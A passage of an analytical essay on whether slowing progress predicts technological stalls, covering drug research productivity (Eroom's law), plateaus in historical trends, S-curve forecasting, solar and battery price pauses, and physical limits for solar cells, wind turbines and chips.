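In the first case, a freeze leads to a stall in about two decades. In the second, approvals take 39 years to drop to five a year, because fewer discoveries also mean that research gets harder more slowly. In the third, a freeze does no harm. A cut would act faster than a freeze in the first two cases. If companies cut their budgets by three-quarters, approvals would drop to about five a year once the drugs already in the pipeline had finished development.

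Drug companies have had growing reasons to cut research spending. In the early 1960s, the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds net income. Scannell found that rising profits hid the problem of falling productivity for decades, until research costs outgrew them. Shareholder returns at American drug companies have fallen since about 2000 and are now similar to those in other industries.

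But low average returns may not make companies stop investing, because a few very successful drugs earn much of the industry's profit. As long as some companies are winning, "it's very hard for other people to walk away from the game", Scannell said in a 2020 interview quoted in *Cancer medicines*. Budgets could therefore keep growing well after the average project starts to lose money, which makes the date of any stall hard to predict from returns alone.

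### Why the return fell

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if everyone could get the Beatles' records free and never tired of them. Drug companies have a similar problem because old drugs keep working after their patents expire and often sell for about a tenth of the original price. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% today. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat several good, cheap ones, so companies move to diseases where research has succeeded less often.

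This is close to the second row of the table, since each successful drug raises the standard for the next one. Success uses up the diseases that are both easy to treat and profitable. That doesn't mean scientists have run out of ideas, since Scannell notes that chemists could make a practically unlimited number of compounds and that many possible biological targets remain unused.

The second cause is the "cautious regulator". Each drug disaster leads regulators to demand more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules afterwards. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive but would horrify people now. If caution grows regardless of what companies discover, a budget freeze would be dangerous, as in the first row.

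The paper called the third cause the "throw money at it" tendency. Companies added staff and projects because research had paid well in the past and being first to market was valuable. Some of this spending achieved little, so companies could cut it and raise the ratio of new drugs to spending without losing many drugs.

The fourth is a bias towards basic research and brute force. Companies expected to produce more successful drugs by understanding molecules better and testing more of them. Chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year after the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. But drugs are more likely to fail in clinical trials today than in the 1970s.

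Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, explain how both things can be true. Before testing a drug in people, researchers try it in cells, animals or computer simulations. The *predictive validity* of such a model is how well its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation and treat research as a series of filters:

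$$\frac{\text{good candidates}}{\text{bad candidates}} \text{ after a filter} = \frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}} \text{ before it} \times \frac{\text{share of good ones passed}}{\text{share of bad ones passed}}$$

Suppose there is one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, and two laboratory filters each pass half of the good ones and 5% of the bad. Each filter improves the odds tenfold, so one good candidate enters clinical trials for every ten bad ones. If each filter instead lets through 10% of the bad ones, one good candidate enters for every 40. Companies then have to test nearly four times as many drugs in people for each success. Testing ten times as many molecules with the same filters wouldn't improve those odds. (These numbers are invented.)

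In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in how many candidates a model can test. Many drug researchers would consider such a change small or impossible to detect.

The two authors also suggest that validity has declined because good models lead to effective drugs and are then no longer needed. For example, infected animals predicted well which antibiotics would work in people. The resulting drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the field. That left diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers. According to Scannell, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

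The simulations show that a small loss of predictive validity could explain a very large fall in returns, but they do not show that validity has fallen. Showing that it has would require a record of how well the industry's models predicted results in patients over several decades. Without that record, predictive validity is an explanation in hindsight, and no one could have tracked it as an early signal.

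### The turn after 2010

Ringel and colleagues (2020) found that the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Scannell, a co-author, puts approvals at 20 to 30 a year before then and about twice that since. He attributes part of the rise to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the patients who have it and build laboratory models with fairly high predictive validity. Most such diseases are rare, and the same methods have helped much less with common ones.

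New drug approvals have stayed high. The yearly counts in FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) average about 46 for 2016–2020 and 47 for 2021–2025, with a low of 22 in 2016 and a high of 59 in 2018. The agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025 and 40 more by 11 September 2026, according to FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 57.

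Short-term changes in the number of new drug approvals can reflect the regulator as much as research. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the FDA approved 26 new drugs in the first half of the year, up from 19 a year earlier, despite staff losses and repeated changes of leadership. One policy consultant told BioSpace that approvals are a lagging indicator of how well the FDA has been running.

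The ratio also depends on spending, which the consultancy Capgemini puts at $83 billion for 2019, when the FDA approved 48 drugs. That is 0.58 drugs per billion dollars, compared with 0.42 in 2008 on Munos's figures, a rise of about 40%, or about 60% after adjusting for general inflation. This estimate is rough because the two spending totals may not cover the same companies. Even a 60% rise would reverse only about six years of a sixty-year decline.

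Capgemini nevertheless claims that Eroom's law persisted through 2024 and that the output of new drugs has remained flat. The FDA's counts contradict the claim about output, and the claim about Eroom's law is hard to believe. If drug approvals per research dollar had kept halving every nine years from their 2008 level, the 50 approvals of 2024 would have required more than $400 billion of research at 2008 prices. Research spending in 2019 was about $70 billion at those prices, so it would have had to grow nearly sixfold in five years.

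A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the upturn in approvals per dollar may prove to be a single step up followed by a slower decline. Approvals have been roughly level for a decade, so any growth in real spending since about 2016 has lowered the ratio again. If spending grew by 5% a year, the ratio would halve every 14 years. It would return to its 2008 level once spending reached about $112 billion at 2008 prices.

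The years around 2010 also give some evidence about a budget freeze. BCG, another consultancy, said companies achieved more in 2014 on flat research spending, partly by choosing projects better. That fits the third row of the table best, although many of the drugs launched that year must have come from earlier, growing budgets.

### Does the turn survive other measures?

The rise in drug approvals looks weaker when measured by the number of patients who could benefit. Half of the new drugs of 2025 had orphan designation, which the FDA gives to treatments for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The other 23 about equal the total number of new drugs in 2008, though some of the 2008 drugs were also for rare diseases. If approvals double while the number of eligible patients per drug halves, new drugs reach no more people than before.

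Sales of new drugs fell even faster than approvals before the turn. A study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reported in the trade magazine MM+M, compared drugs approved in 1996–2004 with those approved in 2005–2010. Approvals fell from an average of 36 a year to 22, and fifth-year sales per drug fell from $515 million to $430 million. Total fifth-year sales nearly halved while research costs almost doubled, so sales per research dollar fell by almost three-quarters in less than a decade. However, the first period was unusually good because it began as the FDA was clearing a backlog of applications.

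Financial returns kept falling after approvals recovered. Deloitte estimates these returns from companies' internal data on individual projects, and its *Ten years on* (2019) calls the 2010s "a decade of decline and transition". Returns don't measure medical progress, because a company can lose money on a valuable medicine, but they do affect whether budgets keep growing.

Health would be the best measure, but Scannell thinks no one can precisely measure the healthy life-years gained from new drugs. Doctors take years to learn how best to use a drug, and surgery and diagnosis change at the same time. The benefits are also uneven. Most new drugs offer small gains, while the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 let billions of people return to normal life. The FDA counts above exclude vaccines because a different part of the agency approves them.

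The standard for approval has changed too. In 2025, 33 of the 46 new drugs went through at least one of the FDA's programmes for speeding up development or review. One of these, accelerated approval, allows a company to rely on early indicators such as tumour shrinkage. Easier rules may therefore explain some of the increase since 2010. Novelty does not appear to have fallen recently, though. The FDA classed 20 of the 46 as the first of their kind, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found them about as innovative as the previous year's.

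### The score

Yearly drug approvals swing randomly by a fifth or more, but by about 1960 an observer with the right data could still have seen that the return was falling. No stall followed in the next sixty years. The same observer could have repeated the warning in any later decade, and some people did give it. Scannell cites a 1980 article in *Nature* about what was slowing drug innovation, and another from 1982 that included speculation about "an end to the search for new drugs". By 1997, progress against AIDS had persuaded some commentators that a golden age was returning, but the lean years of 2005–2010 soon followed.

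The total hides stalls in particular fields. Companies discovered and launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970, and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Progress in antibiotics hasn't stopped completely, since the FDA approved two gonorrhoea treatments in 2025 that work in new ways. To test fairly whether falling productivity foretold the stall in antibiotics, we would need a record of research spending on antibiotics alone. Scannell's account suggests that low returns in the field came after success, when cheap and effective drugs had removed the reason to look for more.

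| Sign | When an observer could have seen it | Stall in new drugs | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer drugs per research dollar | About 1960 | None by 2026 | None | False alarm |
| Longer doubling time for the stock of drugs | 1960s | None by 2026 | None | False alarm |
| Fewer approvals a year | 2005–2010 | None; approvals then doubled | None | False alarm |

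## How often is a slowdown followed by renewed growth?

Technologies that stop improving usually start improving again, but often not for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven measures of progress, including the fuel efficiency of tractors and the height of buildings. At least 11 of the 16 flat periods in its data ended, after an average of 20 years.

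### One S-curve after another

The usual explanation is that a technology is a series of designs, each with its own S-curve. One design nears its limit, another takes over, and the overall trend continues, as it did when airliners went from pistons to jets. (Some people describe reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a second curve for AI.)

In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the design has used up:

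$$\text{growth rate} = g\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

When performance y reaches a third of the design's ceiling K, growth has dropped by a third from its initial rate g and the doubling time is 50% longer. That 50% increase is the threshold used for chips, aircraft and crops. Performance can still triple from that point. If g was 20% a year, the design takes another 14 years to reach 90% of K.

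Suppose that a new design takes over every 20 years, with a performance ceiling ten times as high as the previous design's. Performance grows by an average of 11.5% a year, doubling every six years, for as long as new designs keep arriving. But within each generation, the doubling time lengthens. If there are five generations, an observer who treats this lengthening as a sign of a stall will be wrong four times and right once, and nothing in the shape of the fifth curve distinguishes it from the others.

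Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, turned this picture into advice for companies in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted performance against research effort instead of time, so the slope of the curve is the marginal return. The return rises at first and then falls as the design approaches a physical limit. Foster thought a company should switch to another design when the return starts to fall, before a rival does.

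Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use one of his examples, making phthalic anhydride (an ingredient of plastics) from naphthalene. Progress on that process eventually stopped completely. Another raw material, ortho-xylene, was attractive because it has eight carbon atoms per molecule, the same number as the product. Naphthalene has ten, so two are wasted. A kilogram of naphthalene can yield at most 1.16 kilograms of product, compared with 1.40 for a kilogram of ortho-xylene.

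Foster's advice works well in that case because the technology had a calculable limit and a rival technology had a higher one. Without those conditions, a falling return is a poor reason to abandon a technology. A chipmaker that had abandoned silicon in the 1970s because each doubling took more researchers would have missed nearly all of silicon's progress. The MIT slides describe the S-curve as a tool for asking questions and "not a magic forecasting tool".

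### Whose limit is it?

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested Foster's idea on disk drives in two 1992 papers, one on components and one on overall drive design. Components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different companies.

The magnetic heads that read and write data are the best example. Manufacturers made them from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and many came to believe that ferrite had little room left to improve. IBM moved early to heads made from thin metal films. Fujitsu and Hitachi stayed with ferrite for years and reached recording densities well beyond those at which others had given up. Christensen concluded that forecasting a technology's maturity could cause its lack of progress. A company that expects ferrite to stall moves its engineers to other work, and its ferrite heads then stop improving.

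So a flat curve at one company is weak evidence about the technology as a whole. Tracking the best product from any company over time gives better evidence, but this also fails if every company believes the same forecast and abandons the technology at the same time.

Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) suggests why the next curve can be hard to spot. New disk-drive companies had an advantage when the layout of the whole drive changed, but not when only a component did. The new layouts were mostly smaller drives, which at first held less data than the drives they would replace. They sold to makers of smaller computers, who cared about size. An observer comparing only capacity would have thought the new drives inferior and missed that they were successors.

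Devendra Sahal had offered a different account of the limit in *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). He called a basic design that guides later work a *technological guidepost*, which TheoryHub's entry of that name describes as a sign charting the course of future innovation. Engineers keep the essentials of the design and make many small improvements. Eventually the design reaches its limits of scale or becomes too complex to improve, and further progress requires another basic design.

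In Sahal's account, the design sets the ceiling, which may be far from any limit set by physics. That fits piston airliners and perhaps naphthalene, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. Most disk-drive companies would have said that ferrite heads were already as good as they could get, but Fujitsu and Hitachi showed that further improvement was possible.

### The AI Impacts survey

Jeffrey Heninger, the survey's main author, took his data from Sahal's book and AI Impacts' collection of historical trends. He identified the flat periods by eye, without a statistical test. He counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years, so the technologies spent nearly half their time on plateaus.

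The total of 18 seems to include two periods in which growth in the energy of particle accelerators slowed but didn't stop. The table leaves those out and sorts the other 16 by what happened next.

| Outcome | Measure, with the year each plateau began and its length |
|---|---|
| Progress resumed | Steam power plant efficiency (1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years); altitude record for crewed flight (1935, 16); land speed record (1909, 12; 1939, 24); tallest structure (1963, 46); superconductor temperature (1988, 27); light intensity (1943, 17; 1976, 19); fibre-optic capacity times distance (1985, 5); longest bridge span (1937, 45) |
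| Unclear | Pulling force of locomotives (1955, 10); land speed record (1970, 27) |
| Still flat when the data stop | Tractor fuel efficiency (1940, 30); steam power plant efficiency (1960, 10); altitude record (1970, 53) |

The two unclear plateaus end at or just before the last data point. For land speed, that point is ThrustSSC's supersonic run in 1997, which broke the record by a wide margin. The new record still stood 25 years later, so the run may have been a single jump between two plateaus.

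Treating plateaus with no recorded end as finished makes the average plateau look shorter than it is. Altitude has been flat for 53 years so far, and tractors had been flat for 30 years when their data ended in 1970.

The chance of recovery after a technology has already been flat for a while is more useful to a forecaster. Eleven of the plateaus lasted more than ten years. Four of those ended before their twentieth year, and at least eight ended eventually. A technology that had been flat for ten years therefore had roughly a one in three chance of resuming growth within the next ten. This is a rough estimate from very few cases, but it suggests that predicting that progress will resume is quite different from predicting that it will resume soon.

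The survey is probably inaccurate for several reasons, which don't all bias it in the same direction. Seven of the 16 plateaus began between 1933 and 1943, and AI Impacts notes that the Second World War moved research to other priorities, so those seven are closer to one event than to seven independent ones. Many of the measures are records, which stay flat until someone makes the effort to beat them. AI Impacts also assembled its collection for another purpose. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) searched 37 trends for sudden leaps, and a search like that is likely to turn up technologies whose plateaus ended with one.

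Grace's longer records also show that renewed growth can take millennia. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly 4,000 years later. The first structure to exceed the Egyptian record by more than 20% was the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

Light intensity follows the same pattern as clock frequency and aircraft speed. Lasers raised the record by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years before 1976, but it then stayed the same for 19 years. Similarly, a new class of ceramics raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts from about 30 to 125 kelvin between 1986 and 1988, after which it levelled off for 27 years. In both cases, a new basic design or material brought the renewed growth, and most of the gain came almost at once.

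### Steps with long waits

If plateaus are this common, the smooth S-curve may be the wrong shape. In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, Sood and Tellis (2004) used data on 23 technologies to ask whether the curve was a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their 2005 article in the *Journal of Marketing* covered 14 technologies in four markets. They found sharp improvements separated by long periods with none. They also found that the performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, whereas Foster's diagram shows the new technology starting below the old, crossing it once and staying above.

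In computer monitors, for example, liquid-crystal screens first beat cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996. The tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes throughout, and their recovery must have seemed to support that decision. Samsung backed liquid-crystal monitors and became the world's largest maker of them.

In 2012, Sood and colleagues compared forecasting models on 804 yearly observations, and only their own model did better than assuming no change. It predicts how long a technology will stay flat and how far it will then jump, using both that technology's history and the histories of the other technologies in the data. The table below gives forecast errors for the five years they held back for testing. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and the last column converts them to percentages.

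| Forecast | Median error | Roughly equivalent to missing by |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change | 0.24 | 27% |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 31% |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 57% |

Adding information such as the technology's age and the number of competitors cut the step model's error to 0.13. But even then, the model was best or tied for best for only ten of the 25 technologies. The three samples also share many markets, so their results aren't independent.

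A forecast of "no change" is less safe than the table suggests, because a median doesn't show the large misses, which matter most to anyone worried about betting against a recovery. None of the models that used the extra information came within a factor of three for light-emitting diodes, which were improving very quickly at the time.

The average wait between improvements gives some idea of when a flat spell becomes unusual. It is about 3 years for liquid-crystal screens, nearly 6 for conventional batteries (measured by energy per kilogram) and 14 for gas-discharge lamps. Five flat years would therefore be surprising for the screens but ordinary for the lamps. Technologies with longer average waits also tended to improve in larger steps, so a long wait does not mean that a technology is nearing its limit.

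### Two price rises that looked like stalls

Some false alarms have nothing to do with S-curves. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year for decades, then stayed at roughly $3 to $4 per watt of capacity from 2004 to 2008. The doubling time for watts per dollar went from about seven years to practically infinite. By 2012 the price had dropped to less than $1 a watt. A steady fall of 10% a year from $3.50 in 2004 would have brought it to only about $1.50 by then, so the later drop more than made up for the pause.

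The cause was a shortage of purified silicon. Subsidies, especially in Germany, had raised demand for modules faster than silicon producers could build plants. The spot price of silicon rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Modules used about 10 grams per watt, so at spot prices the silicon in a watt went from about 30 cents to $4, more than the whole module sold for. Most manufacturers paid much less under long-term contracts. Still, a rise of that size could easily hide several years of other improvements, and manufacturers were cutting thinner wafers and getting more electricity from each one.

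Lithium-ion batteries had the same problem for a shorter time. In an annual survey by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, the average price of a battery pack fell from about $1,200 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $132 in 2021, after inflation. In 2022 it rose for the first time in the survey's history, by 7% after inflation, to $151.

The price of lithium carbonate had risen from under $10 a kilogram in early 2021 to around $80 in late 2022. A kilowatt-hour of battery needs about 0.6 kilograms, so at spot prices the lithium carbonate in it went from costing less than $6 to nearly $50. Pack prices rose by only about $10 per kilowatt-hour. Contracts delayed some of the increase, but other costs were probably still falling. BloombergNEF correctly blamed raw materials at the time, but expected pack prices to start falling again in 2024. They fell a year earlier, to $139 in 2023, then to $115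 in 2024 and $108 in 2025.

Solar was clearly a false alarm, but the battery case is less certain. Adjusted for general inflation, storage capacity per dollar grew by about 20% a year between 2010 and 2021, but by only about 9% a year between 2021 and 2025. The doubling time rose from three and a half years to more than seven. Anyone who said in 2022 that battery prices had stopped falling was wrong, but the fastest years may have been over. The ten-year limit used for the other technologies doesn't run out until 2032, so it is too early to call the battery slowdown a false alarm by that rule.

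### Could anyone have told the difference at the time?

For solar modules and batteries, an observer could tell fairly easily whether raw material prices were behind a slowdown in price declines. They could multiply the price of the raw material by the amount in each unit, subtract the result from the unit's price, and see whether the remainder was still falling. The price of silicon and the plans for new silicon plants were public.

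The airliner, chip and wheat stalls suggest two further checks, which are whether anyone knows how to remove the cause of a slowdown and whether removing it would be profitable. Silicon producers knew how to build another plant, but chip designers in 2003 had no way to keep lowering voltage, despite strong reasons to do so. Dutch farmers could probably harvest more wheat with better timing and healthier soil, but potatoes earn more. High silicon prices, by contrast, made it profitable to invest in the production that would lower them. These checks come from cases whose outcomes are known, so they need testing on others. They also would not have predicted the recovery in drug approvals, which was partly due to genetic methods whose value was hard to judge while approvals were low.

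A visible successor is a weaker clue than it seems, because there are often several candidates and observers pick the wrong one. During the silicon shortage, many investors backed thin-film modules, which need little or no silicon. When silicon became cheap again, conventional modules won back most of the market, and Solyndra, the best-known American thin-film company, went bankrupt in 2011. According to Sood and colleagues, General Motors spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells for cars, but lithium-ion batteries overtook them. Supersonic airliners had 122 orders but did not replace subsonic ones. In 2022, however, the obvious candidate in batteries was a good one. Lithium iron phosphate cells, which use no nickel or cobalt, were already cheaper and on sale in large numbers.

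Sometimes the successor is visible only on a different measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft then got faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record. In 1919 one had the range for a non-stop crossing, and it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that someone watching the right trends could have predicted a similar leap, from bombers to intercontinental missiles. For the Atlantic crossing, the right trend was aircraft range.

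## Does distance to a known physical limit give a better warning?

A physical limit shows how much improvement is left, which a growth curve alone can rarely show. It is a worse guide to when progress will slow. The efficiency record for silicon solar cells is at 96% of its limit, yet since 2024 it has risen about twice as fast as its average rate since 1974.

### Can a growth curve reveal its own ceiling?

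It would be convenient to work out a ceiling from the growth record, without any physics. Rearranging the logistic equation seems to allow this. Write y for performance, y′ for its gain per year, k for the original growth rate and L for the ceiling. The current growth rate g is y′/y, so:

$$y' = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right) \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{y}{L} = 1 - \frac{g}{k}$$

Suppose growth seems to have fallen from 40% a year to 30%. Then y/L is 1 − 30/40, or a quarter, and the ceiling is four times the present level. The table shows how much this estimate changes if the true current rate is 38% or 20%.

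| Current growth per year | Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | Years until 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5% | 20 | 13 |
| 30% | 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 50% | 2 | 5.5 |

Errors of this size are easy to make with a few years of noisy data, and they make the estimate of the ceiling very unreliable. The estimated date changes less, because a technology growing this fast can grow tenfold in a few years. But both columns are valid only if the curve is logistic.

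The slowdown in Koomey's law shows how a longer doubling time can mislead. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites doubling times of 1.5 years before 2000 and 2.7 years after. On a logistic curve, that slowdown would mean that chips had already reached 44% of their ceiling, so efficiency could little more than double again. But at one doubling every 2.7 years, efficiency rose more than 300-fold between 2000 and 2023.

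Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such estimates fail. Early data contain plenty of information about the original growth rate, but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. In the logistic equation, the factor 1 − y/L acts as a brake that tightens steadily from the start. Other S-curves have other brakes. In one of their examples, the brake is completely off until performance reaches half the ceiling:

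$$y' = k\,y \times \min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2y}{L}\right)$$

Growth here is exponential until the technology reaches half its ceiling. Two technologies with the same starting level and growth rate, but with ceilings of 10 and 1,000, would have identical records until they reached 5, so no one could tell them apart before then, even with perfect data.

Fitting a logistic curve still produces a ceiling and an inflection point, but early fits tend to put the ceiling too low and the inflection point too soon. Sandberg and colleagues fitted curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fitted one was repeatedly close to the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve has its inflection point at half the ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate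 as a lower bound in most cases.

In another test, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy early readings, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. The method considered only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer, so these results overstate its accuracy.

Forecasts of "peak oil" show the same bias outside simulations. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak in about 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He assumed that yearly production follows a bell-shaped curve, which makes the running total an S-curve. American output peaked in 1970, though hydraulic fracturing raised it above that level in 2018. Forecasters repeatedly announced that world production was about to peak, but it kept rising,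 at least until Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021. Those forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, since the amount of oil is finite. Not all of them fitted S-curves, however, so the method doesn't explain all of their errors.

One rule of thumb holds that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would consider the rule only when independent evidence fixes the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay that preceded their paper, gives the example of a disease, which can't infect more people than there are in the population. The irreducible loss of AI models lacks such evidence because researchers estimate it by fitting a curve.

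### Silicon solar cells

Physics limits the efficiency of solar cells. Light frees electrons in a material such as silicon, and each material has a *band gap*, the minimum energy needed to free one. Light with less energy than the band gap passes through unused, and any energy above it is lost as heat. The cell must also re-emit some of the light it absorbs. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser used these losses to calculate the maximum efficiency of a *single-junction* cell, which has one light-absorbing material. This *Shockley–Queisser limit* is about 33.5% in ordinary sunlight for a material with the best band gap.

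Silicon's limit is lower, partly because its electrons can pass energy to one another instead of emitting it as light. *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025* (Shen, Zhao and Liu, 2026) cites a paper that puts this limit at 29.4%. The table compares it with the record for laboratory cells.

| Date | Record efficiency | Share of silicon's limit | Percentage points gained per year since previous row |
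|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 17% | 58% | |
| 1985 | 20% | 68% | 0.27 |
| 1999 | 25.0% | 85% | 0.36 |
| 2014 | 25.6% | 87% | 0.04 |
| May 2024 | 27.3% | 93% | 0.17 |
| September 2026 | 28.29% | 96% | 0.42 |

The records up to 2014 come from Green (2015), *Forty Years of Photovoltaic Research at UNSW*. His team at the University of New South Wales set 18 consecutive records, including the 1999 record, which was 24.7% until a recalibration in 2008. The 2024 figure is from pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024), and the latest is from Bellini (2026), *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*.

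Efficiency grew by about 1.5% a year, in relative terms, both in 1985–1999 and since 2024. If it followed a logistic curve towards 29.4%, the recent growth should have been about three-quarters lower. Differences in measurement may have exaggerated the recent gains. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) describes a 28.1% cell whose edges the testers had shaded, whereas the best cell tested without shading reached 27.8%. Even that cell is at 95% of the limit, and the record has not slowed as it has got closer.

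The limit does support one forecast more firmly than a growth rate or a falling return could. Silicon cells can gain only another 1.1 percentage points of efficiency, an improvement of 4%. At the recent pace, the record would reach the limit in less than three years, so progress must soon slow sharply and then stall.

The same limit would have been misleading in 2010. The record had been almost flat for about a decade at 85% of the maximum, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that silicon would improve little further. In 2014 Panasonic passed the record by combining two existing designs, and Chinese manufacturers have since raised it much further.

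Guesses at a *practical* limit were worse. Researchers had once proposed 20%, which Green says became the "four-minute mile" of the field. His team passed it in 1985. In 1984 he had predicted that 25% was a realistic target, which was a good forecast for the next 30 years but not a ceiling.

Gallium arsenide, a more expensive material with an efficiency limit of 33.5%, had a similar plateau. Its record efficiency stayed at 25.1% from 1990 to 2007, according to *Photonic Design* (2013). Here the theory behind the limit helped show what was wrong. A cell can approach its maximum voltage only if it emits light almost as well as a good light-emitting diode, because any other way for electrons to lose energy lowers the voltage. *Intense Internal and External Fluorescence* (2011) calculated that even a slightly faulty mirror behind the cell would sharply reduce its achievable efficiency. The record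 rose to 26.4% by 2010, and *Maximum efficiencies and performance limiting factors* (2019) gives 29.1% as the best for any single-junction cell.

### Getting past a limit by changing the design

*Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* (2019) points out that the limit makes sense only within the model's assumptions, one of which is that the cell has a single junction. A *tandem* cell stacks two materials. The top one absorbs the high-energy light and the bottom one uses much of what passes through, so the cell wastes less energy as heat.

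LONGi (2026), the Chinese manufacturer that holds the silicon record, announced in July that a tandem cell had reached 35.5% efficiency. The cell has a layer of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well, on top of a layer of silicon. Its efficiency is above the limit for any single-junction cell, which the company puts at 33.7%. The company's tandem record has risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year since November 2023. LONGi puts the theoretical limit for this type of cell at up to 43%.

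A forecast that solar cells would stall at 33.7% would already have failed, although nobody has broken the Shockley–Queisser limit. But factories may not be able to switch designs in time to avoid a pause. In PV Tech's *‘Companies have become increasingly sophisticated’*, Green expects some delay in commercialising tandems because perovskites are not yet stable enough. The efficiency of ordinary solar panels could stall for some years after silicon reaches its limit, even while laboratory tandems keep improving.

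Wind turbines have a limit too, but a turbine's output can grow without approaching it. A turbine takes energy from the wind by slowing it down. If it stopped the air completely, no more could flow through, and if it didn't slow the air at all, it would collect nothing. Let a be the fraction by which the wind has slowed when it reaches the rotor. In an idealised flow, it slows by the same amount again behind the rotor, and the share of its energy that the turbine captures is:

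$$C = 4a(1-a)^2$$

This is highest when a is one-third, which gives 16/27, or 59.3%. The German physicist Albert Betz published the result in 1920, and engineers call it the *Betz limit*. Large modern turbines capture roughly 45% to 50% of the wind's power at their best wind speed, so a rotor that reached the limit would raise their output by between a fifth and a third. Doubling the rotor's diameter quadruples output because the turbine catches four times as much wind. Most of the growth in output came from larger rotors and taller towers, which someone measuring progress by efficiency would have missed.

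### How much more efficient can processors get?

Ho and colleagues tried to calculate a ceiling for the energy efficiency of computer chips. Almost all the energy in a calculation goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

$$\text{energy per operation} = \underbrace{Q \times N}_{\text{transistors}} + \underbrace{c \times \ell \times N \times V^2}_{\text{wires}}$$

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch is assumed to charge one wire of length ℓ, where c is the charge a metre of wire stores per volt and V is the voltage.

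Landauer's principle sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable transistor needs ten to a hundred times as much. The other quantities depend on engineering, so they chose a plausible range for each. For example, they assumed that a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per operation. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the theoretical minimum is 0.036. They considered that minimum impractical and used 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

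They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The middle estimate of the ceiling was about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The standard deviation was a factor of five, so the ceiling could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times the H100's level. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will reach the middle estimate in about 2044, and raising or lowering the ceiling by a factor of five moves that date by only six years. This forecast is more useful than the one from the logistic curve, though it assumes that progress won't slow before the limit.

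It also applies only to conventional chips, which turn nearly all the energy of each switch into heat. Ho and colleagues did not assess reversible computing, which would recover some of that energy.

| Technology | Limit | Record | Share of limit | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cells | 29.4% | 28.29% (2026) | 96% | Nearly flat from 1999 to 2014, then faster |
| Single-junction cells of any material | about 33.5% | 29.1% (2019) | 87% | Gallium arsenide flat from 1990 to 2007, then faster |
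| Silicon–perovskite tandem cells | up to 43% | 35.5% (2026) | 83% | 0.6 percentage points a year since late 2023 |
| Wind turbine efficiency | 59.3% | about 45–50% for large turbines | 76–84% | Little left to gain, but output grew with size |
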